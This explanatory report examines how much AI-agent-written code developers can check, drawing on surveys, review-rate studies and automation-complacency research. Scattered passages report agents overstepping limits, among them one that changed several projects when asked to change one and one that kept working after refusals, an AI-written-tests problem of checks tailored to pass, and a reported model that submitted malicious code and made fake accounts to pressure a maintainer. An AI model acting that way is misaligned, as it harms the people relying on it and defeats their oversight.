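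The most often repeated figures on checking come from two companies that sell products to address the problem. Sonar, which sells code-quality tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report. It found that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing. Reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, according to 38% of respondents.

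Developers may check more AI-written code than the gap between 96% and 48% suggests. Many wouldn't "fully trust" even their own code, and someone who checks nine changes out of ten doesn't "always" check. A developer can also commit code first and test it before merging it. In *The Half-Life of Knowing How*, paddo (2026) nevertheless concludes from these figures that about half of developers check AI-written code and that the rest of the code ships anyway. paddo does warn that both companies sell remedies.

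The other company is Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers and reports a fivefold increase in median review time, with 31% more pull requests merged without any review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* gives the increase in review time as 441.5% and explains that Faros compared periods of low and high AI adoption in the same teams. Faros has records of what teams did, but notes that its findings are specific to organizations on its platform.

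Neither Faros figure directly measures how carefully developers check code. Review time is usually the time between two recorded events, so it can rise because requests wait longer in a queue. If "31% more" refers to the number of unreviewed requests, their share may hardly have changed, because the same teams completed 34% more tasks. A 31% rise in the share would be more worrying.

### Approving what agents do

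An agent can cause harm that developers won't see by reading the finished code. While building the date filter, for example, an agent might ask to run a command that clears the test database. If the command points to the live database instead, it will delete customers' orders, even if the filter's code is correct. Many agents therefore ask for permission before running commands, changing files or using outside services.

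For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work, then surveyed 115 more to see whether the same patterns were common. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

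Their caution depended heavily on what the agent wanted to do:

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They are more likely to allow read-only access | 98% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |
| They would never allow access to sensitive data | 62% |
| They would never allow full administrator access | 56% |

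Approving most requests quickly can be sensible. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but if 95% of the prompts are harmless, that rate isn't lax. Still, someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may also click it for a harmful request. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

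After refusing an agent's request, a developer may not know whether the agent has complied. One interviewee rejected several requests while debugging with OpenAI's Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents also sometimes used the permissions they had to do more than users asked. One with access to a whole workspace changed several projects when its user had asked it to change only one.

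Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked developers about approving seven kinds of agent action, from accessing the internet to reading files that contain passwords. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of all respondents, 21% often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review.

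Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers check more carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may also run into more problems, so the difference probably doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless. The survey can't establish whether developers learned of the problems before or after they began approving actions without close review.

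### The load on volunteer maintainers

A company can hire more reviewers or assign fewer changes, but volunteer open-source maintainers have less control over how many submissions they receive. A maintainer may need an hour to find out that a submission an AI wrote in a few minutes doesn't work. Salerno and colleagues mention research by Baltes and others on developers' discussions of AI "slop", in which review burden was one of the main complaints.

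The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who found vulnerabilities in it. By 2025 the project was receiving many AI-written reports that sounded plausible but described no real flaw. According to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, fewer than one in twenty reports that year described a real vulnerability. The maintainers couldn't safely ignore any report, since it might have been real. They ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit unchecked reports.

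Most of these reports were not pull requests, and the payments gave people a reason to submit that most projects don't offer. But curl's maintainers responded to overload in another way, by trying to reduce the number of reports they received rather than reading each one less carefully. A developer whose manager has set a target for merged pull requests can't easily do the same.

### Does a heavier workload reduce care?

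The most detailed evidence comes from the company that set out to double its merged pull requests. He and colleagues found that the number of requests grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

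The share of requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, but the number of requests tripled. The number with a comment therefore rose by roughly 70% (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. This fits the researchers' finding that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

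Reviewers seem to have done about as many detailed reviews as before, but those reviews covered a smaller share of the code. If complacency were the main cause, the number of commented reviews per person might have fallen too, so the pattern looks more like a limit on people's time. However, reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, or leave only a trivial comment.

The company also expanded automated AI reviews from about 19% of requests to about 84%, and late in the period it began approving some requests automatically. Part of the fall in human review therefore resulted from management decisions, and individual reviewers may not have become less careful. When people did review requests that the company had labelled as AI-written, they left about 9% more comments than on the same author's other requests of similar size.

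Less thorough review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These measures can miss rare failures and code that works now but will be hard to change later.

Surveys link workload to how carefully developers check code more directly, but only weakly. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (a correlation of 0.24) or felt pressure to keep up with others (0.21). The strain of monitoring may lead developers to approve such code, but agents may also be harder to monitor when developers don't understand the code.

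Some developers say that pressure makes them check less. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything", then testing the result and shipping it. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A hurried developer may sensibly skip that reasoning, though, to have more time to check the code itself.

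It is therefore plausible that a heavier workload makes people check less carefully, but so far researchers have mainly found that it coincides with fewer visible signs of review. To test whether it makes people less careful, researchers would have to give randomly chosen reviewers more agent-written pull requests and count how many planted faults they miss. None of these studies did that.

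## How much agent work can one person check properly, and what raises the limit?

A person who spends two hours a day checking can properly read about three medium-sized changes in that time, and agents can easily produce more than that. Some remedies reduce the amount of reading, while others move it to someone else or add new work.

### A capacity calculation

Suppose agents write eight 250-line changes a day for the developer at the online shop, and she reads 400 lines an hour.

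hours of checking = changes × lines per change ÷ lines read per hour

At 400 lines an hour, she needs five hours to check the eight changes, which total 2,000 lines. If she has only two hours, checking all eight means reading 1,000 lines an hour and spending 15 minutes on each change. To keep to 400 lines an hour, she would have to stop after three changes.

Two hours of code review a day is realistic. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week, or about 70 to 120 minutes a day.

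The reading rate comes from a study at Cisco, summarized in a CM Crossroads article. In the ten months up to May 2006, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews, covering every change to a conferencing product. The article recommends reading at most 400 to 500 lines an hour and 200 to 400 lines at a time. It concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. A developer who fits eight changes into two hours is reading at 1,000 lines an hour.

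The company that sold Cisco its review software ran the study. Reviewers may have gone faster through easy code that had fewer defects to find. The reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large ones could have raised the average.

Other research suggests that 400 lines an hour is too fast. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half the defects in their code, but missed a good share even at half the speed assumed here. Formal inspections, in which team members prepare separately and then meet, are slower. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, they cover 90 to 125 statements an hour, and inspecting 500 statements can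 take 40 person-hours. Few teams would spend that long today, although *Design and Code Inspections* (1976), the paper that introduced the method, reported 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in inspected code than in code checked by a less formal walk-through.

All these rates are for human-written code. Agents' code may be easier to read because it is more regular, but checking it also seems to involve more than reading. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. Running the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, and writing feedback ranked nearly one place lower.

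The calculation so far also assumes that every change is acceptable. If the developer sends one back, she has to check the new version too. When a share *p* of versions is acceptable, she reads 1/*p* versions of each change on average:

hours of checking = changes × lines per change ÷ (lines read per hour × *p*)

The success rates OpenAI published for its own agents in November 2026, in *Research acceleration*, give a sense of how widely *p* might vary. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Each row below changes one thing about the original case.

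| Case | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Lines an hour if she has two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Eight changes of 250 lines, all acceptable | 5 | 1,000 |
| 16 changes | 10 | 2,000 |
| 125 lines per change | 2.5 | 500 |
| 79% of versions acceptable | 6.3 | 1,270 |
| 46% of versions acceptable | 10.9 | 2,170 |
| 25% of versions acceptable | 20 | 4,000 |

The last three rows are probably too pessimistic. The developer often needs to read only the lines that changed since the previous version, and an agent that has her comments should do better the second time. A failed research task at OpenAI also isn't the same as a rejected pull request at a shop.

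Many developers are far below eight changes of 250 lines. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers opened about 2.5 pull requests per active day in April 2026, and the median request changed 61 lines. Reading two and a half requests of that size takes 23 minutes, although the median doesn't reflect the effect of a few very large ones.

Anthropic is at the other extreme. It disclosed in a securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). An engineer who contributed 50 lines a day in 2024 (an invented figure) would now contribute at least 2,250, or 5.6 hours of reading. Anthropic had earlier put the multiple for the second quarter at eight, as The Decoder reported, adding that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Either output per engineer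 rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, or Anthropic counted code differently for the two figures.

### Why care falls before time runs out

Research on people who supervise machines suggests that they check less well in the fifth hour of reading than in the first, though most of this research was done in control rooms, cockpits and laboratories. The calculation assumes no such decline.

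Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where people monitor machines and take over when the machines fail. But people who rarely do a job by hand lose the skill they need to take over, and they lose track of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

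A developer who opens an agent's pull request after an hour on something else is in a similar position. Unlike a chemical plant, the code can wait, so she can take the half hour she needs, but that uses up a quarter of her two hours.

Bainbridge also drew on studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. This may not carry over well to code review, because code stays on the screen and reading it is more active than watching a clock. Still, reviewers also seem to tire. The Cisco article advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, which draws on a 2010 book about software research, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten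 minutes in the first hour of the day, provided she reads fewer than about 50 lines in that time.

Errors may also be harder to find simply because they are rare. In a laboratory task resembling airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If code review is similar, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as agents improve. Suppose faults fall from 20 per hundred changes to 2, while the share that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 30%. The number of faults that get through still falls, from 2 per hundred changes to 0.6, so better agents are worth having even if they make people worse at checking.

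Automation complacency is a different problem from tiredness. In "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research, much of it from aviation, and concluded that complacency appears when monitoring competes with other tasks for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. In one 1993 experiment behind this conclusion, people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other flight tasks by hand. They missed many of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task.

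A developer who checks one agent's work while three others run is in the first of these situations. The finding is probably the most relevant one from outside software, because it applies even if she has enough hours in total. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with coding agents.

The direct evidence from software is mainly self-reported. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers agreed that code review drained them more than it did before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. They also reported less patience and focus for it, with 53% agreeing and 19% disagreeing. One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." These answers rely on developers' memories of how review used to feel, but they fit the slower reactions that White and colleagues measured in students who read code with AI.

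Reviewers also know less about the code they review. When colleagues wrote every line by hand, a reviewer could ask them why a line was there. In the same survey, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said less often. Reviewers used to save time by reading less closely when the author had a good record. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because a senior engineer's name on it no longer shows that she thought about the code.

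### What a missed error can do

Most errors that get through are ordinary defects. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix to an email product that solved the reported problem but broke the mail view people use nearly all the time. The team noticed only after merging it.

According to the Cisco article, reviews of mature code should turn up 20 to 30 defects per thousand lines, and reviewers should find about 15 an hour. At those rates, the developer's 2,000 lines would contain 40 to 60 defects. If she rushed through them in two hours, she would find about 30 and miss roughly 10 to 30. These figures are for human-written code from 2006, and many of the defects were presumably minor.

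Security flaws are harder to notice because the software appears to work. The date filter could return the right orders and still let a customer see someone else's by changing a number in the web address. Every test of the filter would pass, and no customer would complain until somebody exploited the flaw. More rarely, an agent does something its users never intended. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that an Anthropic model under test had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

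### Giving people less to read

The simplest remedy is for agents to make smaller changes. Reviewers at Cisco found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said the pull requests they had recently encountered were too large at least half the time, and 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding.

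Splitting changes doesn't reduce the total. Sixteen changes of 125 lines are still 2,000 lines and five hours. The developer reads each one better, but she has to write more instructions, and her colleague may need several changes open to understand one feature. She saves time only if the agent writes less code, which depends partly on what she asks for. Gəruslu argues that when a request is vague, the effort of checking grows faster than the size of the output, and contrasts asking for a test of one method with asking for the complete backend of a shopping cart. This advice is based on experience, without measurements, but following it takes little effort.

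A cap on parallel agents reduces human work more reliably. By the earlier formula, a developer who reviews for two hours a day at 400 lines an hour can check 3.2 changes of 250 lines each, so she starts no new run while three changes are waiting. She could also run only one agent at a time, which would remove the competing tasks that produce complacency.

A cap reduces output, by five changes a day in this example. If those five are worth as little as METR's survey of technical workers implies, the loss is modest. But no study has tested a cap, and one is hard to keep when a manager counts merged pull requests. Gəruslu suggests setting a fixed amount of time for reviewing AI output. That alone doesn't limit the number of changes, so the developer would be back to reviewing 1,000 lines an hour.

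An employer can also give people more time to review. Four hours a day would let the developer check six changes. This deliberately adds to human work. In Newman's survey, 31% of developers said their organization had assigned more people or hours to review. Fewer (27%) said management had encouraged or rewarded code review, but more named this than extra people or hours as one of the two most helpful measures, perhaps because reviewers who get no credit for careful reading won't use extra hours for it.

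A developer can keep her review hours the same but spend more of them on the riskier changes. Suppose two of the eight changes handle payments or personal data. At 400 lines an hour, those two take 75 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes for the other six, or seven and a half minutes each. She would have to review those six at 2,000 lines an hour, so she would hardly be reading them. Choosing which changes go almost unread is better than skimming all eight, provided she judges the risk correctly. A change to how the shop stores dates may look harmless but break every invoice. Gəruslu would have senior engineers review anything that affects security or the overall design. This makes sense, but it gives more work to the people with the least time.

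Ranganathan and Ye suggest pauses, such as requiring one counterargument before an important decision, and sequencing, which means moving work forward at agreed points and holding non-urgent notifications until then. A developer could check the agents' finished work at eleven and three o'clock, for an hour each time. She would read the same number of lines with fewer interruptions, and neither session would exceed the Cisco limit.

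Pauses add little work, but they leave the agents idle for part of the day and make colleagues wait longer. Ranganathan and Ye didn't test their proposals. In Newman's survey, 21% of developers said they now grouped related reviews to avoid switching between subjects, though this practice ranked last of eight ways to manage attention.

### Tests and preparation by the author

Once someone has written a test, a computer can run it on every version with little extra work. Before the agent starts, the developer might decide what the filter should do when the start date is after the end date, when an order arrives at midnight and when there are no orders. She spends perhaps twenty minutes on this, and then doesn't have to work out those cases from the code each time.

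She saves much less if the agent decides what to test. If it wrongly assumes that the filter should leave out the last day, it may write a test that confirms the mistake. Some of Newman's interviewees had seen AI-written tests that were empty or tailored to the code. In the survey, 34% said requests lacked evidence of adequate testing more often, and 34% said this happened less often.

Authors can also review their own requests before submitting them. This was the most popular of the 14 measures in Newman's survey that don't depend on AI reviewers, with 27% placing it among the two most helpful. Explaining the purpose of the change and why the author made particular choices was second, at 26%.

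The Cisco study has older evidence for both. In about 15% of its reviews, the code's author had added notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found almost no defects in these reviews. The researchers read 300 of them to see whether authors had caught the defects while writing the notes or the notes had made reviewers less careful. They saw reviewers arguing with the notes and looking beyond them, and concluded that the authors had caught the defects.

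Writing notes for the reviewer moves work from the reviewer to the author, and can reduce the total if it prevents a round of comments and corrections. However, the benefit seems to come from the author rereading the code. If an agent writes the notes, nobody has reread the code, and the reviewer has more text to read. When developers merge their own changes, often nobody else reads the code, so the author's check may be the only one.

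### AI reviewers

Another AI system can read a pull request and comment on it within minutes. Whether this saves people time is disputed. In *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025), Microsoft wrote that its AI reviewer covered over 90% of the company's pull requests, more than 600,000 a month, and helped engineers complete them sooner.

The survey by Newman and colleagues a year later is less encouraging. None of its four measures of how much developers used AI for review, or saw AI comments on the requests they reviewed, was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it.

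The study didn't measure the queue, so it can't show that AI reviewers failed to shorten it. Nearly every respondent had some experience of AI review, so there were few people without it for comparison. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Most respondents also thought AI had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who said worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who said slower).

Reviews can get faster without the queue getting shorter. If each review takes a third less time but the number of requests rises by half, total reviewing time stays the same.

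Studies of older AI review tools have produced conflicting results. RDEL's *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?* describes a ten-month study of 238 developers at the electronics company Beko, who used an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. They acted on 73.8% of its comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average length of a review by 23%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that AI reviewers can reduce manual effort but may also add comments without making reviews arrive sooner.

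How much time an AI reviewer saves a developer seems to depend largely on who deals with its comments. Suppose the reviewer finds enough faults to raise the share of acceptable versions from 46% to 79%, which cuts the developer's checking time from 10.9 hours to 6.3. If each of the eight changes comes with ten comments and she spends two minutes judging each comment, she loses 2.7 of the 4.6 hours she saved. The number of comments and the minutes are invented. If the agent that wrote the code works through the comments before she sees it, she keeps the whole saving.

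Newman and colleagues recommend something close to this, with code authors going through rounds of AI review before asking a person. A drawback is that agents sometimes act on bad advice. One interviewee had seen AI comments that sounded sensible but made no sense, and had seen code authors introduce problems by following them.

AI reviewers also miss things. In the survey, 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent might also misread a request in the same way. An AI reviewer can take over much of the search for routine faults, but a developer who reads less because it found nothing risks becoming complacent about both the agent and the reviewer.

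### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can spare people from reading some of the code. In formal verification, someone states precisely what a program must do, and a proof shows that it does so for every input the statement covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so people don't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

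The time a person needs then depends on the length of the statement, which can stay short while the code grows. Suppose 40 lines of precise requirements cover the developer's 2,000 lines of code. They are dense, but even at 50 lines an hour she would finish in 48 minutes, instead of the five hours she would need for the code. If an agent rewrites the code, it can also redo the proof, and she has nothing new to read unless the requirements change.

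The developer does have to write or check the requirements, which is new work and takes a skill few developers have. A proof covers only those requirements. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a common source of security flaws, but doesn't establish that the library does what its users want.

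Proofs therefore suit widely used libraries better than most of what the online shop needs, because a library's requirements are stable and a flaw in it affects many people. The developer could have an agent prove that the date filter never shows a customer someone else's orders, but she would still have to find out whether customers want to filter by the date they ordered or the date the parcel arrived.
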